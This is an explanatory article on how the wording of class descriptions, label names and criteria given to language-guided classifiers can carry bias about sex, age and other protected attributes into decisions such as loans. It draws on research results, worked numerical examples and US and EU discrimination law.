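# How written class descriptions carry bias about protected groups into classifier decisions

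## What is a classifier defined by a written description?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applications into approve or refuse. Most classifiers learn their classes from labelled examples, which are past cases already marked with the right answer. Others are given a written description of what belongs in a class and apply it to each new case. "Class description" is a general name for such a text, which can be an explanation, a rule, a set of criteria, a policy, a job posting or even a bare label name.

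Suppose a 34-year-old woman whose record shows a steady salary and no missed payments asks a bank for a loan. Two branches run the same model on her record. At one, a loan officer has described the class "approve" with the sentence "applicants with a steady salary and no missed payments usually repay". At the other, the sentence is "men with a steady salary and no missed payments usually repay". If the first branch approves her and the second refuses, the wording caused the different decisions, because nothing else differed. The question is how much such wording affects who gets a loan or a job or is labelled a suspect, and what can undo the effect.

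A reader can easily spot the word "men" in a description, but may not notice a problem if the description mentions a neighbourhood or a college where one group predominates.

### Two ways to define a class

To build a loan classifier from examples, a lender supplies thousands of past loans, each labeled repaid or defaulted. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels, without anyone stating a rule. *CLUES* (Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava, 2022) contrasts this with how a person might learn about mushrooms from one sentence, "a mushroom is poisonous if it has pungent odor".

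*Leveraging Multiple Teachers for Test-Time Adaptation of Language-Guided Classifiers* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) uses the term language-guided classifier for a model that predicts a label from a case and a class description. The prediction is written as M(X, e), where X is the case and e is the description, or explanation. A classifier that learned only from examples has the simpler form f(X). Editing e can change a language-guided classifier's decisions without retraining. In principle, researchers can also isolate the effect of the description by keeping X fixed and varying e.

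An instruction such as "Can you classify this mushroom as poisonous or edible?" sets the task and leaves the criteria to the model, while an explanation, such as the sentence about odour, supplies a criterion. A biased explanation can therefore introduce a criterion that the model would not have used otherwise. With a neutral instruction, the model can still use a bad criterion of its own.

### Tables, prompts and label names

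In CLUES, a benchmark for learning from explanations, each case is a row of a table. Menon and colleagues turn the row into text, such as "odor | pungent", and pair it with explanations of a sentence or two that link features to a label. A person or model, called the teacher, writes each explanation. One explanation for a travel-insurance task is "most college graduates have taken travel insurance". A model called ExEnt scores how well each explanation fits the row and uses the scores to assign a label.

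Large language models take the description and the case together in one prompt, and the wording of the description can vary widely. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of office documents, uses three prompts that differ only in how fully they describe the sixteen document categories. The first gives only the category names, the second gives definitions fitted to the benchmark's own documents, and the third gives dictionary definitions. In the second prompt, "budget" includes campaign contribution requests and check stubs, which few people would guess from the name. The categories are kinds of document, so the comparison doesn't measure anything about groups of people, but a test of biased wording needs the same design.

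For images, the description can shrink to one word. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, a model that they trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Training gives an image and its matching text similar vectors, which are long lists of numbers. To make a classifier, a user types in class names and the system wraps each one in a phrase such as "a photo of a doctor". The winning label, as *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) sets out, is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector, a measure of how nearly the two point the same way:

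predicted label = the class c that maximises cos(image, text of c)

The labels compete, so adding a label or rewording one can move images that previously went to another.

### From parsed sentences to prompted models

*Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2017) describes an early system of this kind, which classified emails. The study collected 1,030 emails and 235 statements that people wrote to teach seven email concepts. A parser turned statements into yes-or-no tests that the classifier used as features, so "it asks for your bank account number" could help identify phishing emails. The classifier still needed a few labelled emails. About a quarter of the statements went beyond what the parser could express, such as "These emails are from weird addresses", which the system in effect ignored.

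A year later, in *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification*, Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2018) trained classifiers without labelled examples. They converted the adverb in each statement into a probability, using values they chose by intuition: 0.95 for "always", 0.70 for "usually" and 0.05 for "never". "Emails that I reply to are usually important" became P(important | replied) = 0.70, and training moved the classifier's predictions on unlabelled emails towards that figure. The conversion does not depend on the subject, so "Men usually repay" would become P(repay | man) = 0.70.

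In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock and colleagues (2018) converted explanations into labelling functions, rules that assign provisional labels to unlabelled examples, and then trained an ordinary classifier on those labels. One task was to find married couples in news articles, and one explanation was "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2". That wording already refers to sex, though the task doesn't affect decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. With 30 explanations the classifier reached an F1 score of 50.1 out of 100, where F1 combines how many of the couples it found with how many of its finds were right. Training on 3,000 individual labels gave 41.8, and it took 10,000 labels to reach 55.0. On that task, 30 explanations were more useful than 100 times as many labels, and a slanted explanation could have a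 similarly large effect.

In 2022, CLUES expanded the field from a handful of tasks to 36 real and 144 synthetic ones, and 133 human teachers wrote the explanations for the real tasks. Researchers soon began using prompted language models for much of this work. Wei and colleagues ran three of them, T0, OPT and Flan-T5, alongside ExEnt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) announced models that classify text using any written policy a developer supplies at the time of use.

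The change makes bias harder to find. The 2017 parser had a fixed vocabulary, so an auditor could see which feature a sentence referred to, and words outside the vocabulary, such as "weird", were ignored. A prompted model accepts "weird", "professional" or "a good fit", and most likely interprets them using what it learned in training.

### Measuring a gap between groups

The counts below describe 200 imaginary loan applicants and one imaginary classifier.

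| Group | Applicants | Would repay | Approved | Approved and would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| Women | 100 | 50 | 45 | 35 |

A **protected attribute** is a characteristic that law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. The one in the table is sex, which divides the pool of 200 into two groups of 100. The US equal credit regulation, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), also lists race, color, religion, national origin, marital status, age and income from public assistance.

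A **proxy** is a feature that is not itself protected but correlates with a protected attribute. If women are 50% of all applicants but 80% of the graduates of one college, then naming that college raises the chance that an applicant is a woman from 50% to 80%. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features "redundant encodings" and say they are why ignoring the protected attribute does not work. The statistical idea is broader than the current legal one in US lending. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026), a federal rule of April 2026 says that neutral criteria break the credit law only to the extent that they function as proxies applied with discriminatory intent.

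The **approval-rate gap** is the difference between two groups' rates of receiving the favourable label, which here is 60/100 − 45/100 = 0.15. Researchers use "statistical parity" or "demographic parity" to mean a gap of zero. Some prefer the ratio of the two rates, here 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021) gives as an alternative.

Hardt and colleagues object to parity as a goal for two reasons. A lender could achieve a gap of zero by approving well-qualified men and unqualified women at equal rates. And if repayment rates differ between the groups, even a perfect predictor would have a nonzero gap. They propose comparing only people who would repay. The **true-positive gap** is the difference between groups in how often these qualified people receive the favourable label, here 45/50 − 35/50 = 0.20, and a gap of zero is equality of opportunity.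 Equality of opportunity is closer than parity to what most people mean by fair treatment, but it is harder to measure because a lender does not find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

A **matched pair** is two versions of one case that differ only in a protected attribute or a proxy for one. If a model scores the male version of a loan application 0.62 and the female version 0.55, the difference is 0.07, and with a cut-off of 0.60 only the man gets the loan.

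The **description effect** is the change in a group gap when only the class description changes. If the approval-rate gap is 0.15 with the sentence about men and 0.04 with the sentence about applicants, the description effect is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11. Matched pairs can't measure this effect because they change the applicant's data and keep the class description the same.

### Three places the bias can come from

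A gap of 0.15 is not enough to identify its cause. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that measures using only outcomes, predictions and group membership cannot distinguish between situations that differ in how the features, group and outcome depend on one another. For a language-guided classifier, the gap has at least three possible causes.

One source of bias is the description, as with the sentence about men. Another is the data about the person. The applicant's record may state her sex or contain a proxy for it. It may also reflect earlier unfairness, such as a low salary from an employer who underpaid her. The third source is what the model learned in training. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, gave CLIP photographs of Members of Congress and a list of 300 occupations. When they counted even weakly matching labels, the women's labels included "nanny"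 and "housekeeper", and the men's included "prisoner" and "mobster". Everyone pictured had the same job and was matched against the same list. Clothes or pose may have contributed to the difference, but learned associations are the likelier explanation.

These causes also combine. A model can label someone a criminal only if somebody includes "criminal" among the labels, and the model's associations then affect who receives that label. Agarwal and colleagues call the choice and wording of classes "class design", and they list it beside training data and algorithmic decisions as a source of bias. They also ran an experiment that varied only the description. CLIP sorted 10,000 face photographs into labels for race and sex, plus three crime-related labels and four non-human ones such as "animal". People aged 10 to 19 received a crime-related or non-human label 29.5% of the time, against 13.9%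 for people aged 30 to 39. When the researchers added the label "child", the rates fell to 14.7% and 13.4%.

Adding a single word as a new label therefore shrank the gap between those age groups from 15.6 percentage points to 1.3, a description effect of 14.3 points, with the same photographs and the same model. This is strong evidence that the set of labels matters. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rewording labels, because the new label gave the model another option for young faces and the wording of the offensive labels stayed the same.

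Other researchers choose their wording to avoid the first cause. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tests whether image models can tell urban from country cars without relying on the background. Its prompts use "compact" or "pickup" instead of "urban" and "country", which could describe the scenery as well as the car. The wording is the same for every model, so the test compares models and does not estimate the effect of the description.

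### A risk that accuracy cannot show

The loan example has a direct precedent in the 2023 paper in which Wei and colleagues introduced TALC, a method that combines explanations from several teachers. In their limitations section, they describe how an explanation can be subtly corrupted by tying a protected attribute such as gender to a label such as loan approval. They leave the analysis of such explanations to future work. In their ethics statement, they add that teachers may describe a label "in terms of sensitive or inappropriate features", and that biased explanations can lead to biased predictions.

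The experiments varied the descriptions, for instance by reversing the labels in good explanations, and three of the six tasks concern people: contraceptive choice, liver disease and travel insurance. But they measured only accuracy, the share of cases the classifier gets right, which can stay the same while the gap between groups changes. In the table of loan applicants, the classifier is right about 80 men and 75 women, so its accuracy is 155/200 = 77.5%. If a new description gave women the men's results and men the women's, accuracy would still be 77.5%, but the approval-rate gap would change from 0.15 in favour of men to 0.15 in favour of women.

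## How do protected attributes get into a description, and when may they stay?

Age and sex can get into a class description without any ill will. A person may notice a pattern in a few examples, a language model may draw on associations from its training, or an organisation may write down what it has done before. They can also get in through sabotage, which is what Wei and colleagues had in mind when they warned of an explanation that ties gender to loan approval.

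### What people write after sixteen examples

Menon and colleagues collected the real explanations in CLUES through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Workers first saw good and bad explanations for a dummy task and took a qualification quiz. They then looked at 15 or 16 labelled rows from one table and wrote at least two explanations of the logic behind the classes. Before a final test, they could try their explanations on new rows and refine them. In all, 133 workers wrote 318 explanations.

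The procedure made teachers more likely to mention age or sex, though nobody asked them to. Workers in the pilot had struggled with more than five or six columns, so the researchers cut most tables to the five columns most informative about the label. If age was one of the five, a teacher had only four other columns to write about.

With only sixteen rows, a teacher can also mistake chance for a pattern. Suppose half of all patients are over 40, age has nothing to do with the disease, and a teacher sees eight sick patients. The probability that at least six of the eight are over 40 is (28 + 8 + 1)/256, or about 14%, so roughly one teacher in seven would see a pattern that does not exist. In CLUES the columns did carry some information, so teachers were more likely to overstate a real pattern. In the final test, the teachers classified 64% of the rows correctly, and people who had only the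 teachers' explanations classified 55% correctly.

The teachers' backgrounds may matter too. Menon and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States with a strong approval record. Based on a 2016 survey of the platform, they warn that this screening probably favoured the white, college-educated, young, and low- to middle-income groups already over-represented there, and that this probably affected the language of the explanations. They released no personal details about the 133 teachers, so nobody can check whether older teachers would have written differently about age.

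Wei and colleagues printed all the explanations for six of the tasks, along with the ExEnt model's accuracy with each one alone. Age appears in the explanations for all three tasks that concern people.

| Task | Explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | "Patients over the age of forty are liver patients" | 42.6% |
| Liver disease | "Age group above 40 ensures liver patient" | 37.4% |
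| Liver disease | "Some people have minimum age and they are liver patient" | 50.4% |
| Travel insurance | "Travelers who are 29 and older take traveler insurance" | 34.4% |
| Travel insurance | "Most college graduates from 26 to 34 have taken travel insurance" | 43.2% |
| Contraceptive choice | "Women with high education age 40 and under", whom the teacher linked to long-term contraception | 43.4% |

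None of the printed explanations uses sex to separate men from women. The words "women", "wife" and "husband" occur only in the contraceptive task, where every case is a woman. The real explanations therefore show how easily age gets into a description, but the sentence about gender and loans is still hypothetical.

The first two sentences in the table mean nearly the same thing, but switching from the first to the second caused the same model to classify six fewer of the same 115 test patients correctly, a drop of 5.2 percentage points. A change in wording that alters predictions can also alter the gap between older and younger patients, which the accuracy figures do not show.

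Both sentences led to accuracy below chance on this two-label task. That may be partly due to ExEnt, which got only 48.7% right on the task when it used all the explanations together. Still, "ensures" is a very strong word for a teacher who has seen sixteen rows, and another teacher with the same kind of evidence linked the disease to a low age.

### From a group average to a rule for one person

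About 48% of the real explanations in CLUES are generics, statements about a kind of thing without specifying how many members they apply to. One example is "Being over 50 increases the risk of a stroke". If 2 in 100 people under 50 have a stroke and 8 in 100 people over 50 do, the sentence is true. But a classifier that treats it as a rule would put everyone over 50 in the "stroke" class, including the 92 in 100 who don't have one.

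A quantifier such as "most", "some" or "usually" appears in 52% of the explanations (an explanation can belong to several categories). A claim with a quantifier is more honest because it allows for exceptions. For the synthetic tasks in CLUES, Menon and colleagues gave "usually" a value of 0.70, as Srivastava's team had, and 30% of the time their program changed the label that a "usually" rule had assigned. They set "often" at 0.50 and "frequently" at 0.30, though many readers would take the two words to mean the same thing. They did not assign such values to quantifiers in the real explanations.

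When a description gives a group average and the classifier must return a yes or a no, the decisions can exaggerate the difference between groups, even if the number was well chosen. Suppose 70% of men and 45% of women in some pool repay their loans, and the classifier has no other information about them. If it must give each person the likelier label, it approves every man and refuses every woman. A 25-percentage-point difference in repayment becomes a 100-point difference in approvals, and "men usually repay" has the same effect as "men always repay". Other information about each applicant, such as salary, would soften the result but not remove the basic problem.

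### What a language model adds from a column name

A language model can write criteria without seeing any examples. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a model the names and types of a table's columns and asked for short rules, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. For a diabetes table, the rules included "Glucose < 140" with a confidence of 10, "BMI < 30.0" with 9 and "Age < 30" with 8.

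Their program then arranges the rules into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a label. It tries the rules with the highest confidence first and uses a few labelled examples, sometimes only two per class, to choose between rules with equal scores. It adds a high-confidence rule if the rule improves the sorting of those examples even slightly, which is a weak check against rules based on mistaken beliefs about a group. Finally, the language model can overrule a label in the tree if its confidence in another label exceeds 0.7.

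In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues asked four models to classify rows directly, once with the real column and label names and once with placeholders such as "Column 3". Across six newer datasets, hiding the names lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, by about 20 percentage points on average. On a table of loans, one model's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 34.0%. Since the rows did not change, the models got much of their accuracy from what the names mean.

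A heading such as "Sex" or "Age" is itself a small part of the class description, and a model can attach its own associations to it before anyone has written a rule. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the biases of the underlying model, but they did not test it for gaps between groups.

Other systems also let the model look at the data. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 build decision trees step by step, with tools for testing and pruning each branch. Building a tree took at most ten minutes and about 30 cents, and the finished tree runs without a language model. Bias can enter the tree through associations the model learned in training and through group differences it finds in past labels. But anyone can read the finished tree, so a test on sex is easy to find, although a test on a proxy for sex is not.

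The criteria can also be a short program. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (2023) reproduces a function that GPT-4 wrote to judge employability from features named in a user's prompt. The prompt included age but did not say which ages to favor, and the function gave candidates aged 30 to 50 a high probability of employment.

*FairCoder* (2025) tests whether a good example prevents this. The prompt shows the model a function that scores candidates only on non-sensitive attributes, then asks for a similar function, with sensitive attributes listed in the documentation. The paper counts the answer as biased if the function uses one of those attributes to score some subgroup higher. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) applies the same tasks to models that reason before they write, with 540 occupations and 95 medical treatments. It also examines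 whether the position of a sensitive attribute in the prompt makes a difference.

In the closest study for lending, *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini for functions that assess credit risk using columns that include age, sex, housing and savings. One prompt told the model to use every column, and another let it choose the essential ones. A third asked which attributes a credit assessment needs and only then revealed the columns. A fourth did the same but also explained what a protected attribute is.

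The researchers then took each person's record, changed one protected attribute and ran the function again. They called a function biased if the decision changed for more than 10% of people, a threshold they chose because no theory supplies one. Chen and colleagues found that bias remained common across protected attributes and datasets, even after they tried four ways of reducing it.

This study varied both the instructions and the applicants' data. A prompt that requires the model to use an applicant's sex partly causes the result, so prompts that make this optional are better evidence of what the model adds on its own.

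A model-written description of an image class can carry a cultural assumption. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) asked GPT-3 for visual features that help recognise a category in a photograph, then used CLIP to check each image for them. For "wedding", GPT-3 mostly specified a groom in a tuxedo. When the researchers replaced the tuxedo with other clothing, such as a dashiki or a kimono, the system became much better at recognising weddings from other cultures.

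The researchers changed only the description, so the improvement is direct evidence that its content matters. But the edit also gave an image more ways to count as a wedding, which would explain some of the improvement. CLIP already leaned towards Western weddings when it had only the category name, so the tuxedo in GPT-3's description reinforced that bias. "Tuxedo" doesn't name an ethnic group, and a reader who has only been to weddings with tuxedos could easily miss the problem.

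### Criteria copied from past decisions

An obvious way to write a class description is to summarise the policies, case notes and records of earlier decisions that an organisation already has. Suppose a lender's files show that it approved 80 of 100 men with steady salaries and 50 of 100 women with the same records. "We have usually approved men with steady salaries" is an accurate summary of those files. If the lender then uses that sentence as the description of "approve", it is instructing the classifier to repeat the same pattern.

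Deleting the word "men" would help but might not be enough. The files record loan officers' decisions, not who repaid. A classifier built to reproduce those decisions will match them more closely if it uses a proxy for sex.

A model may choose a different person when asked to predict a decision than when asked to make one. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications and different demographic profiles. It asked who was *likely* to be selected and, separately, who *should* be. In one scenario, two candidates of different races were competing to interview for a technician's job. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the white candidate would get the interview, citing documented discrimination, but picked the other candidate when asked who should get it.

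The researchers counted how often each model treated the two people equally and subtracted one rate from the other:

separation = share of equal answers to "should" − share of equal answers to "likely"

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average separation of 0.55 and Opus 4.6 had 0.52, so both treated people equally much more often when deciding than when predicting. GPT-5.5 had −0.14, mainly because it gave equal answers to nearly all the prediction questions. Where the two people differed in race, Opus 4.6 distinguished between them in 82% of predictions and 32% of decisions. When models distinguished between people in their predictions, they usually favoured the historically privileged person, although three of the six tended to favour the other person in education.

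These models have learned about past discrimination and will reproduce it if they interpret that as the task. A description that begins "we have usually approved" encourages that interpretation, while "approve applicants who can afford the repayments" does not. Applying the benchmark result to loan criteria is an inference, because Bhargava and colleagues varied the question rather than a class description and had no lending scenarios.

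The results also depend on details of the prompt. In hiring and housing, the "should" version also told the model to select one candidate, and the average separation was close to zero. In these forced choices, all six models favoured the candidate listed first. After the researchers averaged over both candidate orders, the remaining demographic preference in hiring was for the marginalised candidate. In a simplified prompt, removing one word, such as "should" or "likely", changed a model's average separation by as much as 0.46.

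An organisation's texts do not always add bias. Lee and Nwankwo (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, predicted housing placements from a table and from notes by street outreach workers. They judged that a model without task-specific training showed no more bias with the notes than with the table alone. A model they trained on the task and gave summaries of the notes was more accurate and had smaller disparities. But the notes describe individual people, so they are part of the case, not of a class description. If a manager condensed hundreds of them into one sentence about "clients who do well in housing", that sentence would be a class description, and it could still contain a group average.

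### Age in a medical rule and sex in a lending rule

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines bias as an unjustified disparity caused by an attribute that "should not logically affect the outcome for a given task". In practice, it tests whether a program gives the same result for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute. A stroke rule that uses age fails this test, and so does a loan rule that uses sex. The test detects dependence on the attribute, but someone still has to decide whether that dependence is justified.

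There is a fairly good case for using age in a medical rule. Ageing changes the body, so a patient's age can provide information about stroke risk that the other columns lack. The label often leads to a blood test or a closer examination, which is a small burden for a healthy person.

Sex is much harder to justify in a lending rule. The applicant's salary and payment history bear directly on whether she can repay, and a lender that wants to know more can ask about her debts. If the rule is wrong about her, she loses the loan and has no obvious way to prove the mistake.

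Protected attributes are not always justified in medical descriptions, however. A rule that treats "Age < 30" as a sign of no diabetes could delay the diagnosis of a 28-year-old who has it. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* lists different sensitive attributes for different tasks. Its list for hiring has gender, race and age, while its list for deciding which patients get treatment first includes gender, race, income and insurance status. Insurance status may well predict which patients received treatment in the past, but it doesn't indicate which patients need it.

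### Can accuracy justify a protected feature?

One side of this dispute holds that a protected attribute is information like any other. If it improves predictions, leaving it out means more wrong diagnoses or more bad loans, and some of those mistakes will harm the group the omission was meant to protect. Leaving it out may also achieve little, because other features often encode it, as Hardt's team pointed out.

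Opponents object to judging a person by the average of a group she did not choose. They add that the model may be less accurate than it appears, because if the past labels reflect unfair decisions, a model that repeats the unfairness will score well against them.

A lender that knows only its applicants' sex can become more accurate by refusing all women. If 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women would repay, approving everyone is the right decision for 100 of the 200 applicants, or 50%. Approving only the men is right for the 55 men who would repay and the 55 women who would not, which raises accuracy to 110 of 200, or 55%. But it also means refusing all 45 women who would have repaid.

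A true statement about group averages can be useless or very harmful, depending on the cut-off for a decision. If 90% of men and 80% of women would repay a loan, the better guess for any individual is that they will repay, and knowing their sex doesn't change that guess. But if the lender requires an 85% chance of repayment, the sentence "men are safer borrowers" leads it to reject all women. Of every 100 women, it then refuses 80 who would have repaid in order to avoid 20 who wouldn't.

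Accuracy on new cases should be a minimum requirement for keeping a clause that names a protected group. "Age group above 40 ensures liver patient", with 37.4% accuracy, does not meet it. Even when a clause is accurate enough, whoever writes the description should check whether something closer to the outcome, such as an enzyme level or a payment record, would work as well without naming the group. Such a substitute will usually exist for sex in lending, but sometimes not for age in medicine.

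Bhargava and colleagues use equal treatment as the standard for their benchmark, but they note that supporters of affirmative action may want a decision-maker to favour the marginalised candidate when qualifications are equal. On that view, a description could include a protected attribute as a deliberate correction, and whether it was objectionable would depend on which group it favoured.

### The legal tests

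US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as a lender would by acting on the description "men with a steady salary usually repay". Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage, as a preference for graduates of one college might.

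In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) explain how a disparate-impact claim works in hiring under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Plaintiffs first show unequal outcomes, often using a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The employer can reply that the disparity comes from job-related criteria consistent with business necessity, such as a skill the role requires. That reply is no defence to intentional discrimination, so it cannot justify a description that openly favours men. Yu and colleagues contrast business necessity with redlining, meaning disparities that pass through stand-ins for a group, such as a name or an address.

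They turn the distinction into a sum. The total effect of sex on a CV's score is

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

If men score 6 points higher than women on average, 1 point might be a direct effect of gender, 3 might come from differences in education and experience, and 2 might come from names and addresses. Business necessity could justify at most the 3 points from education and experience.

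Yu and colleagues estimated these parts for language and vision models that scored about 61,000 synthetic CVs built from US population statistics. They examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, CV format and protected attribute. The disparity ran through qualifications alone in only 6 combinations, while qualifications and proxies both contributed in 53. In another 6, a direct and an indirect effect cancelled out, so the total looked like zero. The study varied the applicants' data but kept the same job description for each occupation, so it doesn't measure the effect of the description. Its results suggest that business necessity will seldom excuse a whole disparity.

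The result depends on how the researchers sorted the features. They counted education and years of experience as legitimate and the applicant's name and state as proxies, but they accept that the sorting may differ by place or industry. For example, an employer who writes "must live within an hour of the site" would want to count the applicant's address as legitimate.

The United States has a separate statute for credit discrimination, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the April 2026 rule that Orrick summarised, a loan description that names no group is hard to challenge for disparate impact unless its wording is a deliberate proxy. A description that names sex can still be challenged as disparate treatment.

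The Act lets a lender use age in a scoring system that is empirically derived and statistically sound, as long as the system does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. It has no matching exception for sex. A sentence that a teacher wrote after looking at sixteen rows would hardly qualify as statistically sound, and "older applicants are riskier" would break the condition about elderly applicants even if the statistics were good.

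The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless they are used to detect fraud. It requires providers of these systems to examine training and test data for possible biases. A written class description may not count as "data", so the Act's requirements for risk management and testing may be more likely to reveal a biased sentence.

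## How does one sentence in a description change a prediction?

A biased sentence changes a decision only if three conditions all hold. The text has to link a group to a label, as "men usually repay" links men to approval. The applicant's record has to include the applicant's group or a proxy for it. And the model has to connect the two, so that the sentence about men affects the prediction for a record with "sex | male" differently from the prediction for one with "sex | female".

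An anonymised record can still reveal a person's protected group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on anonymised CVs in Singapore. Hobbies and activities helped the models infer gender, and language cues helped them infer ethnicity. CVs associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women. The researchers varied the applicants' data, so their result concerns what a record reveals, not what a job description adds.

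A model can also fail to connect a description to the record. Menon and colleagues scrambled the column names in their synthetic tasks, so that an animal's number of legs might appear under "hair". The explanations stayed the same and every value was still in the row, but ExEnt's accuracy fell to 41.6%, about the same as random guessing (42.2%). Similarly, a clause about men would neither improve nor bias the predictions of a model that could not find the applicant's sex.

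### Scoring each explanation separately

Menon and colleagues first tried adding the explanations to the input of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. This didn't help it with new tasks, so they built ExEnt, which handles one explanation at a time. ExEnt uses a version of RoBERTa trained to judge whether one text follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Here the model judges whether the explanation follows from the row, and it scores the three possibilities as s_e, s_c and s_n.

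A fixed rule turns these into scores for the labels. If the explanation assigns a label, such as "approve":

- that label gets the entailment score, s_e
- the other labels share the contradiction score, s_c, equally
- all the labels share the neutral score, s_n, equally

With only two labels, this becomes:

score(approve) = s_e + s_n/2

score(deny) = s_c + s_n/2

The neutral score adds the same amount to both, so only the difference s_e − s_c affects the result. ExEnt then averages each label's scores over all the explanations and applies a function called softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If the average scores are a for "approve" and d for "deny":

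P(approve) = e^a / (e^a + e^d)

This rule can turn a favorable sentence about one group into a penalty for another. If the model finds that a woman's record contradicts "married men are approved", the rule counts the contradiction as support for "deny", even though the sentence implies nothing about married women.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A married man and a married woman have otherwise identical records, and a bank uses three explanations.

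| Explanation | Man (approve, deny) | Woman (approve, deny) |
|---|---|---|
| "People who have just changed jobs are denied" | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| "People with a steady salary are approved" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "Married men are approved" | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Average | 0.83, −0.17 | −0.17, 0.83 |
| Probability of approval | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Without the sentence about married men, both applicants would have a probability of 0.50. The sentence adds 0.23 to the man's probability and subtracts 0.23 from the woman's. If it had left her probability unchanged, the gap would have been half as large.

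Each explanation has less effect when there are more of them. On the sentence about married men, "approve" scores 3 points higher than "deny" for the man and 3 points lower for the woman, a swing of 6. Averaging over n explanations reduces the swing to 6/n in the final scores. That is 2 with three explanations and 0.6 with ten, which is about the average number of explanations for a real task in CLUES.

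Dilution may still leave the decision unchanged. If the other nine explanations balance out, his probability is 0.57 and hers is 0.43, so with a cut-off of 0.50 he gets the loan and she doesn't. She gets it only if the other explanations together favour approval by more than 3 points, which takes seven of them if each favours it by 0.5 points. Her probability is then 0.52 and his is 0.69, and that gap would still matter if the bank used the probability to set an interest rate.

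The illustration also assumes that the model scores the first two sentences identically for both applicants. A real entailment model may have learned to associate steady salaries with men, in which case a sentence that doesn't mention sex would widen the gap.

### What "usually" and "not" do to a clause

ExEnt has no separate step for quantifiers such as "usually". Menon and colleagues found that on synthetic tasks whose explanations contained these words, it did about as well as a model that saw no explanations. Explanations also helped less when they contained negation or combined several conditions in one sentence. These experiments varied the form of the explanations and measured accuracy, not gaps between groups.

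Ghosh, Menon and Srivastava (2022), in *LaSQuE*, gave each quantifier a strength p between 0 and 1. For an explanation that assigns "approve" in a two-label task, their formulas are:

score(approve) = p × s_e + (1 − p) × s_c + s_n/2

score(deny) = p × s_c + (1 − p) × s_e + s_n/2

Subtracting one from the other gives (2p − 1)(s_e − s_c), so the quantifier multiplies the clause's effect by 2p − 1. The next table adds a quantifier to the sentence about married men and leaves the other two explanations unchanged. It uses simple averaging, though LaSQuE can also learn a weight for each explanation.

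| Wording | Strength p | Multiplier | Man's probability | Woman's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "are approved" | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| "are always approved" | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| "are usually approved" | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "are often approved" | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "are sometimes approved" | 0.30 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The strengths come from Srivastava's team. At these strengths, "often" cancels the clause's effect and "sometimes" reverses it, so a teacher who meant "sometimes" as mild encouragement would hurt the married man's chances. The model can adjust the strengths in training. In the version that did best on most of the synthetic tasks, the strengths clustered above 0.95, around 0.7 and close to 0.

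LaSQuE gives a clause without a quantifier a strength of 1, which is higher than the strength it gives "always". This is questionable for generics, which leave the proportion open. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples ranging from "squares have four sides", which has no exceptions, to "pit bulls attack children", which is true of only a few dogs. "Men repay" could fall anywhere in that range, but LaSQuE would treat it as a certainty.

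Modelling quantifiers improved accuracy. On the synthetic tasks, the best version beat ExEnt by an average of 5.2 percentage points. On the 16 unseen real tasks, LaSQuE reached 61.9% after further changes to its training. A model that accounts for "usually" should also respond more to a biased sentence containing that word, though Ghosh and colleagues did not test this.

Negation was harder to handle. If an explanation rules out a label, as in "applicants with unpaid debts are not approved", the entailment and contradiction scores are swapped. For ExEnt, Menon and colleagues marked by hand which real explanations ruled out a label. A wrong mark would reverse the clause, so "women are not denied" would count against women. LaSQuE's accuracy on tasks with negation improved by 17 points when the model was first trained on tasks without negation, but Ghosh and colleagues still list negation among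 the unsolved problems.

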